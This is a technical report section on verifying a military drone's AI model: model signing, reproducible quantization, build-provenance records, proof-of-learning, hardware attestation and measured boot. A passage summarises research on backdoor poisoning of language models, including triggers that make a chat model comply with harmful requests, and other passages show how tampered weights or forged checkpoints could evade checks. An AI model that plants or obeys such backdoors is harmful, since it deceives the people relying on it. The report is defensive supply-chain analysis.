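CoSAI treats a signature as one party's claim. It distinguishes integrity claims (this model has this hash), provenance claims (this process produced it from these inputs) and claims about other properties, such as a test score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The buyer decides whether to trust A, checks the signature, and takes A's word for the content. If the claim proves false, the buyer trusts A less in future. This may work for a company that downloads many models and can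 drop a bad supplier, but an army with one contractor and 200 drones in the field has fewer options.

The paper proposes three maturity levels. They describe how much an organization signs and checks, so they aren't quite levels of assurance.

- **Level 1, basic artifact integrity:** the contractor signs the drone's files, and the army can check that they are unchanged.
- **Level 2, signature chaining and lineage:** the signature on the 8-bit model also refers to the signed 16-bit model from which the contractor made it.
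- **Level 3, structured attestations and policy:** signed records also cover how the contractor built and tested the model, and the army's software automatically rejects a model whose records break its rules.

CoSAI describes each level only briefly and gives no criteria for deciding whether an organization has reached it. A contract that required "level 2" would therefore have to specify the details. Even at level 3, a signature on a test score prevents others from altering the score undetected, but it doesn't show that the signer ran the test properly.

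The paper acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Elsewhere it goes too far, for example by saying that signing tools make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature shows that a producer released a particular file, so if that file is defective, the signature could just as well be evidence against the producer.

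### How many models carry signatures

Since March 2025, a month before version 1.0 of the signing software came out, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in the NGC catalog. It calls itself the first major model hub to offer signed models. The signing claim covers only NVIDIA's own models, so other companies' models in the catalog may be unsigned.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, is less far along in adopting signing. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) says the format is integrated into Kaggle, but also calls the work an experiment and the result a prototype. The prototype signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account. OpenSSF does not say how many models have been signed.

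IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. In October 2025, the signing package's listing still classified it as alpha software. An army that expects to verify signatures for 15 years should archive the version of the software it used.

Nobody seems to have published a count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face, and the best available count of signatures there is from before OMS. Schorlemmer and colleagues examined 2.02 million commits (recorded changes to a model's files) from 2023, in public repositories with at least five commits. Only about 1,240 commits were signed, and Hugging Face marked 296 of those signatures as valid, which is about one for every 6,800 commits examined. The researchers couldn't find out why the rest failed, because the site doesn't publish its users' keys. A commit signature covers only one set of changes, so a model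 can contain both signed and unsigned work.

The same study suggests that requiring signatures leads to more signing, and that a dedicated tool makes the signatures more likely to be valid. On Maven Central, where signing is mandatory, 97.1% of the files published in 2023 had signatures, but only 72.9% of those signatures were valid. Docker Hub, a site for packaged software, offers a dedicated signing tool but doesn't require its use. Only 1.0% of its 2023 releases were signed, but all of those signatures were valid. News of major attacks, including SolarWinds, had no clear effect on signing at any of the sites. An army that wants signed models would therefore do best to require signatures in the contract and specify the tool.

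## Does the fielded file still match after conversion and compression?

A signature on the drone's 50 MB file doesn't link it to the 100 MB file that the contractor tested. The army still needs evidence that the smaller file is a faithful conversion of the larger one and that the test results carry over to it.

### How conversion changes the bytes

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers, but the drone runs it on a small chip. Moving the network to that chip can take three steps, and each produces new bytes.

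*Quantization* changes the stored numbers. A simple converter finds the largest weight in a block, chooses a scale that maps it to 127, divides every weight in the block by that scale and rounds the results to whole numbers. If the largest weight is 1.27, the scale is 0.01, and weights of 0.3741 and 0.3688 both become 37, so nobody can recover the 16-bit file from the 8-bit one.

*Format conversion* rewrites the network for different software. It may leave the weights unchanged but alter how the file describes the calculation. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) exported two helicopter networks to ONNX, a widely used exchange format. They had to adjust the exported files because the programs that generate code from ONNX support only some of its operations. For one network, none of the generators they considered supported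 a central operation, so they rebuilt the model by hand in another tool.

*Compilation* turns the network's description into instructions for a particular chip. The compiler can change the order of additions and the precision of intermediate results, and both affect rounding. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) mentions that some tools also quantize parts of the calculation on the fly for an accelerator chip. If the drone's software did this while loading the model, the hash of the file on disk would stay the same even though the chip was computing with different numbers.

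The army could avoid part of the problem by testing the 50 MB file on the drone's own chip and putting that file's hash in the baseline, so that the test results and the hash apply to the same file. But tests can miss a small, deliberate change made during conversion, and the army would have to repeat all of them if it later moved to a new chip. Re-derivation, or repeating the conversion from its recorded inputs, provides a separate check on the conversion.

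### What an auditor needs to repeat a conversion

The auditor runs the contractor's converter on the signed 100 MB file and hashes the output. If the hash matches that of the file on the drone, nobody altered the weights between the two files. Open-source developers already check ordinary programs this way, a practice called *reproducible builds*. Liu and Tsai cite a reproducibility rate of over 96% for the packages in one release of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system.

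A rebuild only works if the auditor has everything that affected the output. Liu and Tsai write the conversion as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the converted file and T is the conversion. For the drone, the inputs would be:

- **W, the source weights:** the 100 MB file.
- **θ, the recipe:** the number of bits for each layer and the rules for choosing scales.
- **C, the calibration data:** statistics from running the network on sample images, if the converter uses them to decide which weights need the most accuracy.
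- **M, the other components:** anything else that goes into the file, such as the label map.
- **E, the environment:** the converter's version, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor.

The contractor could easily keep a record of all five. To find out whether publishers do so, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026. GGUF files usually come from llama.cpp, an open-source program that compresses language models and runs them on ordinary computers. Two had no weights file, which left 198 repositories.

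None of the 198 models had enough recorded for a third party to repeat the conversion under the study's protocol. The source weights and any calibration data were available for 148. That count is generous because it accepts the public weights of whatever base model the publisher named, and it falls to 111 if the repository itself must include a full-precision file. All 198 lacked a full record of the conversion environment. The descriptions of 19 models named the version of llama.cpp, but none gave the compiler, processor type or floating-point setting.

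The count is zero partly because GGUF has no field for the environment. An auditor can still reproduce some of the files by guessing a likely environment, trying it, and accepting the result if the hashes match. Liu and Tsai reproduced at least three of the 198 sampled files this way, and they don't know how many more could be.

### The missing recipe and compiler setting

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by one publisher, who discloses more than most. Each repository had a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of a model from the Qwen family of language models. They could reproduce one of the eight files using only what the model's description disclosed.

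They had more success after adding the recipe and a compiler setting. The table shows the results on x86 processors (used in most PCs) and arm64 processors (used in phones and recent Apple computers).

| Model | 4-bit, x86 | 4-bit, arm64 | 8-bit, x86 | 8-bit, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | match | match | match | one tensor differs |
| Qwen3.5-2B | match | match | match | one tensor differs |
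| Qwen3.5-4B | match | match | match | match |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no match | no match | match | match |

In total, 7 of 8 matched on x86 and 5 of 8 on arm64, where a match means that the hash of every tensor agreed. Liu and Tsai left the header out of the comparison because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's local path into it. An army that wanted the hash of the whole file to match would have to keep that path the same or remove it.

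The recipe mattered because the publisher's label was incomplete. "Q4_K_M" is llama.cpp's name for a standard 4-bit preset, but for the three Qwen3.5 models the publisher had stored 75 to 100 tensors differently from the preset, many of them with more bits. An auditor can recover the recipe from the delivered file's header, which lists the type of each tensor. Liu and Tsai reproduced all 23 compressed versions of the smallest model on x86 when they used the recipe, and none when they used only the label.

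The compiler setting controls *floating-point contraction*, which merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction. Networks constantly compute a·b + c. Without contraction, the processor rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, but with contraction it rounds only at the end. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding the product first gives 5.61 and an answer of 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088.

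Real processors keep many more digits, so the difference is tiny, but llama.cpp's converter can magnify it. For most compressed types, the converter tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit can change which one it keeps, and that can change many of the stored numbers in the block. In Liu and Tsai's tests, the arm64 compiler combined the two operations by default but the x86 compiler did not, and three of the four compressed types differed between the two machines. All four matched when contraction was switched off.

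Switching contraction off had almost no effect on quality. Liu and Tsai measured *perplexity*, which shows how badly a language model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. It rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is small enough to be chance. They tested only one model, one compressed type and one collection of text. The setting isn't llama.cpp's default, and a proposal to make it the default was still open in September 2026.

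The remaining mismatches have different causes. The two arm64 tensors contain blocks of zeros, which the two processors store as different codes with the same value. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B file came from an older version of llama.cpp that compiles differently depending on the machine's processor. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of compiler, processor and setting but did not find the one the publisher used, and at best half of the tensors matched. A program that plans to keep a drone for 15 years should therefore record the conversion environment while the computer still exists, and preferably archive a copy of that environment.

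### The calibration file that nobody could recompute

Liu and Tsai used the publisher's own calibration file for these rebuilds. They also tried to recreate that file from the same model and text. The recreated file had the right structure, but none of its 186 sets of importance values matched the original exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%.

Even that was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 tensors when Liu and Tsai compressed it again with the recreated file. Switching contraction off didn't help, and the x86 and arm64 processors also produced different results from each other. The publisher may have used hardware that Liu and Tsai didn't test.

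For the drone, the contractor therefore has to deliver the file of statistics it computed from the calibration images, as well as the images themselves, and include the file's hash in the records. A plain 8-bit conversion that needs no calibration would be easier to audit. In the comparison of four types, llama.cpp's plain 8-bit type was the only one that came out the same on both processors by default. The chip maker's converter might behave differently, so the contractor should run it on two machines before promising a reproducible file.

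Conversion, the step before quantization, was easier to reproduce. In the one repository they checked, Liu and Tsai converted the original developer's weights to a 16-bit GGUF file that matched the publisher's byte for byte.

### A signed record and independent rebuilds

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model sign a manifest of all the inputs, including the calibration file and the environment. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the conversion and publish signed reports of a match or mismatch in a public transparency log, so users don't have to repeat the work themselves. None of the signing or record-keeping specifications Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration file or enough detail to recreate the environment on another machine.

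An army would probably replace the public log with a private one and have a government laboratory do the rebuilding. Unlike Hugging Face users, it can also make supplying the five inputs a condition of payment. The laboratory should compile the converter itself where it can get the source code, rather than run the contractor's copy, because a rebuild with a tampered converter would reproduce the tampering.

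Checking only part of the file saves little work if the auditor needs to catch a small change. If someone has altered m of a file's N blocks and the auditor rebuilds k blocks at random, the chance of catching the change is at most km/N. At 256 weights to a block, the drone's network has about 195,000 blocks. If only one of them is wrong, the auditor has to rebuild 95% of the file for a 95% chance of finding it. Rebuilding the whole file makes more sense, especially when it is this small.

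The evidence for the method comes only from llama.cpp's converter running on ordinary processors, with nearly all the models from the Qwen family. Other popular methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, convert models on GPUs. A GPU splits a sum among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can affect the rounding. Liu and Tsai did not test these methods and expect that some may need attestation by trusted hardware instead.

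Re-derivation also does not check the inputs. The laboratory would reproduce a conversion that used a harmful calibration file, or source weights that someone had prepared to misbehave only after quantization.

### When the bytes cannot be reproduced

If a rebuild nearly matches, the auditor has to decide whether the difference comes from rounding or tampering. Liu and Tsai looked for statistical signs that could distinguish the two, and expressed each weight change as a fraction of σ, the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor.

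For the 4-bit version of a Qwen model, honest rebuilds with and without contraction differed in 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014σ. Liu and Tsai then simulated tampering by moving randomly chosen weights to the next value the format can store. This typically changed a weight by 0.27σ, about 20 times as much. An auditor could count the weights that changed by more than 0.1σ and reject the file if there are too many. A second check on the largest single change catches tampering that consists of only a few large edits.

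The *detection floor* is the smallest share of edited weights that the test reliably catches. It depends on how much the auditor knows about the conversion:

| What the auditor knows | Detection floor | Edits that could hide among 1.1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| the pair of environments, where honest rebuilds differ little | 0.02% | about 200,000 |
| only that it could be any of the five pairs tested | 0.2% | about 2 million |

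At the same rates, 10,000 to 100,000 edits could go undetected among the drone's 50 million weights. The true number may be higher, because neighboring values are closer together in 8-bit formats than in 4-bit ones. At 6 bits, a typical step was only 0.06σ, so most single-step edits would fall below the 0.1σ threshold. The contractor would have to measure a new threshold for its own format.

The floors also assume that the edits are scattered at random. Liu and Tsai confirmed that someone who chooses the edits carefully can stay below every floor and still change an output, so they treat the statistics as describing rounding noise and rely on exact matches for security. An auditor could still use the statistics to find accidental damage, such as a corrupted layer.

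*Lineage tools* run a looser check, testing whether two models have a common origin. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* is an open-source example for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, the kit first compares the two architectures. If that doesn't settle the matter, it compares five features of the weights, including the geometry of the numbers that represent each word piece and the direct correlation between matching layers. Independently trained models show almost no such correlation, even when they have the same architecture.

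Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 of them related. The kit classified 107 pairs correctly (96.4%) and recognized every ordinary quantized or further-trained copy. The published rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair.

A tampered copy of the drone's network would still be related to the original, so a high score can't rule out tampering. The kit is designed to recognize a model after someone has changed it, whereas a configuration audit needs to detect the changes. The kit would be more useful for checking a contractor's claim to have trained a language model from scratch. The drone's vehicle recognizer may not be a transformer, in which case the kit wouldn't apply.

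### How civil aviation handles the same step

Aircraft engineers have to show that software still works after they move it to the aircraft's computer. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are writing a joint standard for doing this with trained models. The standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

The ARP6983 / ED-324 standard is late. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version. By August 2025, the first SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments and the target had moved to June 2026, according to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. An army can borrow ideas from the draft,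 but it can't yet require compliance with a published edition.

The first edition will cover only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service. According to Valot and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, it is also limited to functions whose failure would be "major" or "minor", which excludes the more severe "hazardous" and "catastrophic" categories.

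Under the draft, the developer writes an exact description of the trained model, and engineers build the aircraft version from it. They must then show *semantics preservation*, meaning that the aircraft version keeps the properties the developer verified in the trained model. One way is to show that both versions produce identical outputs, but Valot and colleagues consider this a very hard constraint because engineers would have to reproduce every rounding step of the training software.

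EASA, the European regulator, has similar guidance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that developers must document every transformation between training and use and demonstrate that none of them degrades the model's behavior. A change of hardware also requires a new analysis of which evidence is still valid.

Valot and colleagues propose a way to do this with an error margin. For any input, the aircraft version's error is at most the trained model's error plus the difference between the two outputs. If the trained model is well within its limits, engineers can use the remaining margin as an allowance for rounding. They tested this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, using 4,288 test samples. The strictest of eight performance measures left an allowance of 0.008. A 32-bit version on an embedded PowerPC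 chip differed from the original by at most 0.0000007, and a 14-bit version on a server by 0.002, so both passed. A 12-bit version differed by 0.02 and failed.

A second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, failed at 14 bits. The paper gives its largest difference at that precision as 0.01, which is within the allowance of 0.015, so the published figures are probably truncated.

The lowest precision Valot and colleagues tested was 10 bits, and both networks failed at it. The drone's network uses only 8 bits, but its task tolerates more error because a report changes only when a score crosses the 0.80 threshold. A move from 0.95 to 0.93 has no effect. Suppose the contractor runs the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the drone's network on 10,000 test images and finds that no tank score moves by more than 0.03. Only images that scored between 0.77 and 0.83 could then produce a different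 report. If the 16-bit version was right on 9,300 images, and 120 of those fall in that range, the 8-bit version is right on at least 9,180. The contractor can claim 91.8% accuracy for the fielded file, against 93% for the tested one.

Measuring the 0.03 doesn't require labeled images, because the contractor only compares the two networks' scores. The army could repeat the measurement with its own footage, which the contractor has never seen. The margin still depends on the sample, since an unusual image might move the score further. Valot and colleagues don't offer a proof that covers all inputs, and leave that to future research.

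The draft standard also leaves information security out of scope, and a separate group is only beginning to study it. The error margin was designed for rounding errors, so a saboteur could alter the model and still pass if its scores on ordinary footage barely changed. The army would therefore want the drone contractor to deliver both a measured error margin and a conversion that the army can repeat exactly.

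## What can records of the training and build pipeline add?

Re-derivation links the drone's 8-bit file to the 16-bit file that the contractor tested, but the army still has only the contractor's word for how the 16-bit file was made. Someone could have trained the network on the wrong images, or with a script that nobody reviewed. The old US handbooks let a government validate a contractor's process instead of inspecting the item, and for a trained model the most important process is the training run.

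### How a build service records a training run

Software companies keep such records for ordinary programs. They use a *build service*, a shared system that fetches the source code, compiles it and publishes the result, so that no engineer has to do this on a personal machine. Google (2023) urged model developers to adopt two tools from this world: Sigstore's signatures and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), an industry framework for build records. For the drone, the process could work like this:

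1. An engineer asks the service for a training run and specifies the script, the set of images and the settings.
2. The service starts a clean machine, fetches the script and the images, and hashes both.
3. The machine runs the script.
4. The service hashes the finished weights file.
5. The service writes a record of the run and signs it with its own key.

The record is an in-toto statement, like a model signature, but its predicate holds the details of the run. In simplified form, with invented values, it might contain:

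```
output:              weights16.bin      sha256 4d07b2e9
builder.id:          contractor's training service
buildType:           train a vehicle recognizer, version 3
externalParameters:  script version 8c1fa3, seed 7, 40 passes
inputs:              image manifest     sha256 e15b90c6
                     starting weights   sha256 72f8dd04
```

A release candidate of the SLSA specification explains three of these fields. The builder.id represents everyone and everything the army has to trust to run the training faithfully and record it honestly. The buildType identifies the procedure. The externalParameters are the choices made outside the service, and the specification treats them as untrusted, so the verifier must check them. A rogue engineer could have the genuine service run a doctored script, and the record would still carry a genuine signature. The army would notice only if it compared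 the script version with the one it had approved. It should check the hash of the image manifest the same way.

### What each SLSA level stops

SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | nothing | nothing |
| L1 | a record of how the producer built the package | honest mistakes |
| L2 | a hosted build service that writes and signs the record | tampering after the build |
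| L3 | a service that isolates runs from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | tampering during the build |

An L1 record may be an unsigned text file, which anyone can forge. It would still help the army notice if an engineer accidentally trained on last year's images.

L2 helps against attacks like the one on Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools. The attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the real one. SLSA notes that a build record would have exposed the file, because it had not come from the expected process. An L2 record wouldn't necessarily have stopped the SolarWinds attackers, who were inside the build system. At L3, such attackers would have to get around the build service's internal barriers, which would, for example, prevent a malicious training script from reading the signing key and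 using it to sign a false record.

The current version of the specification, 1.2, also has a Source track for how developers review and protect their code. Neither track deals with a producer who means harm, and SLSA offers no solution to that problem for closed-source software. A contractor that runs its own build service could presumably sign whatever it liked. An army could ask for an outside auditor to certify the service, or run the service itself.

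The level also applies only to the artifact, not to its dependencies. This matters more for models than for most programs, because developers often start from a network that somebody else trained and adjust it with their own images. The contractor's training run could reach L3 even if nobody knew where the starting weights came from.

### Bills of materials and the IETF draft

A *bill of materials* lists what went into a product. SLSA compares the list to the ingredient label on food, and compares its own levels to the safety rules that make the label credible.

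CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, both have versions for models. CycloneDX's ML-BOM lists a model's components and can also record its architecture, training datasets and test results. The fields in SPDX's AI profile include the training method, the training settings and the model's known limitations. Most of these fields are optional in both formats, so a contractor could deliver a valid document with almost nothing about training. The contract should therefore list the fields the army wants.

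The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has received but not adopted an individual draft on "lifecycle attestation" for models. According to Liu and Tsai, it records hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool, plus an error tolerance for each layer. These fields would document the link between the drone's two files, but a laboratory would need more information to repeat the conversion, and a small, targeted edit could stay within the tolerances.

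The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that develops tamper-evident records for photos and video, covers more of the training run. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a signed model record that includes the hash of the training data. It also recommends recording how the developer divided the data into training and test sets, because a saboteur can corrupt a model by changing that division or the order of the examples. Each *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, gets its own record, which lists the previous checkpoint and the dataset as inputs. That would suit long runs, which engineers often stop and restart with new settings.

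According to the same guidance, SPDX 2.3 files carry no signature, so someone who alters a program can also alter its checksum in the SPDX file. An army shouldn't copy the guidance's examples directly, though, because one of them uses SHA-1, which is broken, as the hash for a weights file.

OpenSSF plans to add training data sources and hardware to its model-signing format, so some of this information may eventually travel with the signature.

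### Could a third party repeat the training?

A signed record is still an unverified claim by the service. The most direct check would be for a government laboratory to retrain the network from the recorded inputs and compare the hashes. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) lists the requirements for rebuilding ordinary software in this way: the complete build tools, an environment that always gives the same output, and about as much computing power as the original build. The last two are hard to provide for model training.

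Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness. Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the images, and it may also crop or flip them at random. The computer generates all these choices from a starting number, the *seed*, so a laboratory with the same seed and software can repeat them.

Rounding is harder to control because a GPU can add the parts of a long sum in a different order from run to run. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,004 at each step, which rounds to 1,000. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A different GPU model or a new version of a software library can also change the order.

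In the conversion tests, a rounding difference usually affected only the block of weights where it occurred. In training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so one early difference spreads through the rest of the run. Even without tampering, two runs of the same training procedure can end with about the same accuracy but different values for nearly every weight.

Most training software has a setting that fixes the order of the sums, which usually slows training somewhat. A laboratory could plausibly reproduce a network as small as the drone's by using that setting with the same seed, the same type and number of GPUs, and the same library versions. The contractor should train the network twice and compare the hashes before promising that it can be reproduced.

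Repeating the work for a large language model takes much more computation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 13 billion weights, the largest on 260 billion *tokens*, or pieces of words. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training the largest model once takes about 2 × 10²² operations. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 14,000 hours, and 13 billion weights is small for a current language model.

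### Repeating only part of the run

An auditor could save work by repeating only a short stretch of training from a checkpoint. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model from its halfway point, though their aim was to run new experiments, not to match the original weights. They could do this because Pythia's developers had published their code, checkpoints and *optimizer states*, the running values that a training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. A contractor would have to keep all three for an auditor to repeat part of the training this way.

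In 2021, Jia and colleagues turned this idea into a test called *proof-of-learning*. The developer keeps checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The verifier repeats selected stretches of training and accepts each one if the resulting weights are close enough to the next checkpoint. The test needs some tolerance because exact matches are rare, and other researchers soon found ways to exploit that tolerance by constructing checkpoints that passed without honest training.

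Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded with further checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer commits to a random seed before training, so it cannot choose a convenient one afterwards. The verifier also looks for signs of the listed data in each checkpoint, since a network temporarily fits the examples it has just seen a little too well. They reported that their methods caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

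Even if no checkpoints are forged, sampling can miss a brief change to the training as easily as a small change to a converted file. A verifier who repeats 50 of 1,000 stretches of training has a 5% chance of catching tampering confined to a single stretch.

### Trusting hardware instead of repeating the work

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a build that needs to run only once, inside a trusted execution environment. This environment isolates the computation and signs a statement of what the machine loaded.

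The machine starts from a public image whose hash the buyer knows in advance. A small trusted program in that image opens a sandbox, a closed-off area for code that nobody has to trust. The sandbox downloads the source code and reports its hash to the trusted program, which accepts this report only once, before any of the downloaded code runs. When the build finishes, the sandbox reports the hash of the output. The hardware then signs a statement that covers the image, the source and the output, and the statement goes into a transparency log.

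The sandbox is necessary because the hardware measures only the startup. Without the sandbox, a malicious build script could replace the source hash afterwards. Even in the sandbox, the script can report a false output hash, but the buyer will see that it doesn't match the delivered file.

This approach is attractive for training because it doesn't require anyone to produce the same bytes twice. Hugenroth and colleagues used it to build five software packages that the Debian project lists as unreproducible. Across all eleven test programs, including the Linux kernel, total build time rose 14%, from 82 to 94 minutes, and each build also took about 42 seconds to start. A more secure sandbox increased the total to 134 minutes.

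None of the eleven was a trained model. The prototype runs in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no direct access to other hardware, so it could not train a network on a GPU. A contractor would need a trusted environment that includes the GPUs, and the 14% figure might not apply there.

Hugenroth and colleagues suggest attesting benchmark scores, a use that fits models well. Unlike a score that the contractor only signed, an attested score would show which test program produced it and, if the source snapshot included the test images, which images that program used.

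Two later systems build on this work. *Kettle* (2026) deals with the question of who checks the builder. Each release of its software is itself reproducible, so outsiders can rebuild it and confirm that the trusted part matches its published source. *Attestable Audit* (2026) keeps the product's source code, build settings and output private. The verifier receives a hardware-signed statement with only three values:

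d = (hash of the source, hash of the settings, measurement of the output)

A contractor that refuses to show the army its training script might accept these terms. But the army would learn little from the hash of a script that no independent person has read, so someone the army trusts would have to review the script and record its hash.

The buyer of an attested build has to trust the maker of the hardware. Researchers have broken the integrity protection of some of these environments, including AMD's SEV-SNP. Hugenroth and colleagues reply that the signed statement includes the firmware version, so users can reject anything built on a vulnerable machine and ask for a rebuild. Rebuilding a program may take an hour, but rebuilding the drone's network would mean another training run, probably with different weights, and the army would have to repeat the performance tests.

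They also propose running the same reproducible build on hardware from several makers, so the buyer has to trust only one of them. For training, the runs would again have to produce identical bytes, now on different makers' chips. They suggest that attestable and reproducible builds could each qualify as a new SLSA level 4, but the official Build track still ends at L3.

### Why a data hash can't show that the data are clean

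Suppose a labeler marked every tank under a yellow tarpaulin in the drone's training images as a truck. The contractor then hashed the images and labels, trained the network in a secure environment and signed a complete record. Every hash would match, but the drone would report tanks under yellow tarpaulins as trucks. C2PA describes a dataset's hash as a way to verify that no poisoning attack has modified the dataset, but a hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed.

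Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, measured how much bad data an attacker needs. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They increased the amount of clean text in proportion to model size, and for the two smallest sizes they also tried half and double that amount. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

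Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as success.

The attack never succeeded with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

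The result held in other settings too. The team used triggers to make Pythia switch from English to German and to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, comply with harmful requests. In the Llama experiments, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

But 250 is not a general threshold. Writing gibberish is a simple behavior, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure during training. They don't know whether a more complex backdoor, such as one that triggers a harmful action in a particular situation, would need more examples. They also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. An image recognizer like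 the drone's might need more or fewer poisoned examples.

Still, a spot check of the data would probably miss the poisoned documents. If all the training documents for the largest model were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million. An auditor who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

A detailed record becomes more useful once somebody has found the bad data by other means. If the army learns in the drone's sixth year that one photo supplier doctored its pictures, it can use a manifest listing every image with its hash and supplier to identify which models trained on those pictures. The record of the training run holds only the manifest's hash, so the contract should require delivery of the manifest itself.

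## Is the model that is running the file that was audited?

The manifest and the training record both describe files. When the drone starts, its software copies the 50 MB of weights from storage into memory, and the chip computes with that copy until someone switches the drone off. An auditor who wants to know what the drone is running has to consider three moments:

| Moment | Check | What the check can miss |
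|---|---|---|
| the file is on disk | hashing the files against the manifest | the software loads a different file |
| the software loads the weights | measured boot and remote attestation | the copy in memory changes later |
| the drone has been flying for an hour | hashing the copy in memory, or running test images with known scores | a change between two checks |

Security engineers call the gap between the first two moments a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. Spoczynski and Melara point out that it arises whenever a computer's main processor hashes a model and then sends it to a GPU, because someone could alter the weights on the way. Gan and Ghodsi narrow the gap by hashing the weights as they arrive on the GPU, but they only consider tampering before the weights arrive.

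### Measured boot and remote attestation

*Measured boot* records what a computer loads, starting when it powers on. *Remote attestation* sends that record, signed by the hardware, to someone who wants to check it. If the drone's computer has a security chip, the process could work like this:

1. **Root key:** the chip's maker puts a private key in the chip and certifies the matching public key. The army records which key belongs to which drone.
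2. **Measurement:** at power-on, a small program that nobody can rewrite hashes the firmware before running it. The firmware then hashes the operating system, the operating system hashes the program that runs the network, and that program hashes the model's files. Each layer sends its result to the security chip before the next one starts.
3. **Challenge:** the auditor sends the drone a new random number.
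4. **Report:** the chip signs the record together with the random number.
5. **Comparison:** the auditor checks the signature and the number, and compares the record with the *reference values*, the hashes that an approved drone should produce.

The chip folds each new hash into the record with the formula

Rᵢ = H(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the record after layer i, mᵢ is the hash of that layer, and ‖ means joining the two values. Software can add to the record, but it can't remove an entry without restarting the drone. If someone has altered the operating system, the firmware has already recorded the wrong hash by the time the altered system runs.

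The random number stops an intruder from saving a good report and sending it again after changing the model. A drone with an altered model could still forward the number to an unaltered drone and send back that drone's report. The auditor will catch this only by checking that the signing key belongs to the drone being audited.

The reference values belong in the product baseline, and the contractor has to update them with every approved change to the firmware or operating system. Otherwise a drone that has not been tampered with will fail the check.

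Measured boot often stops at the operating system, so the contractor may have to add a step that hashes the weights. The hardware shows which program ran that step, but the army still has to trust the program, because a badly written one could hash one file and load another.

A report requested an hour into the flight proves that the chip is present and responding, but the record still describes what the drone loaded at startup. If an intruder has since exploited a bug in the running program, the record will not change.

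### What confidential GPUs add

A security chip doesn't stop a server's administrator from reading or changing the model in memory. A trusted execution environment, which can also attest a build, is meant to prevent this. Intel's TDX protects whole virtual machines by encrypting their memory and blocking the administrator's access to it. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to GPUs. A small drone is unlikely to have such hardware, but a server running a language model for a headquarters might.

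*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system in which the processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, and the GPU releases the keys for the encrypted session only after the reports pass verification. The hardware encrypts the links between processor and GPU and between GPUs. The hardware measures the software loaded at launch, so that software still has to hash any weights it loads afterwards.

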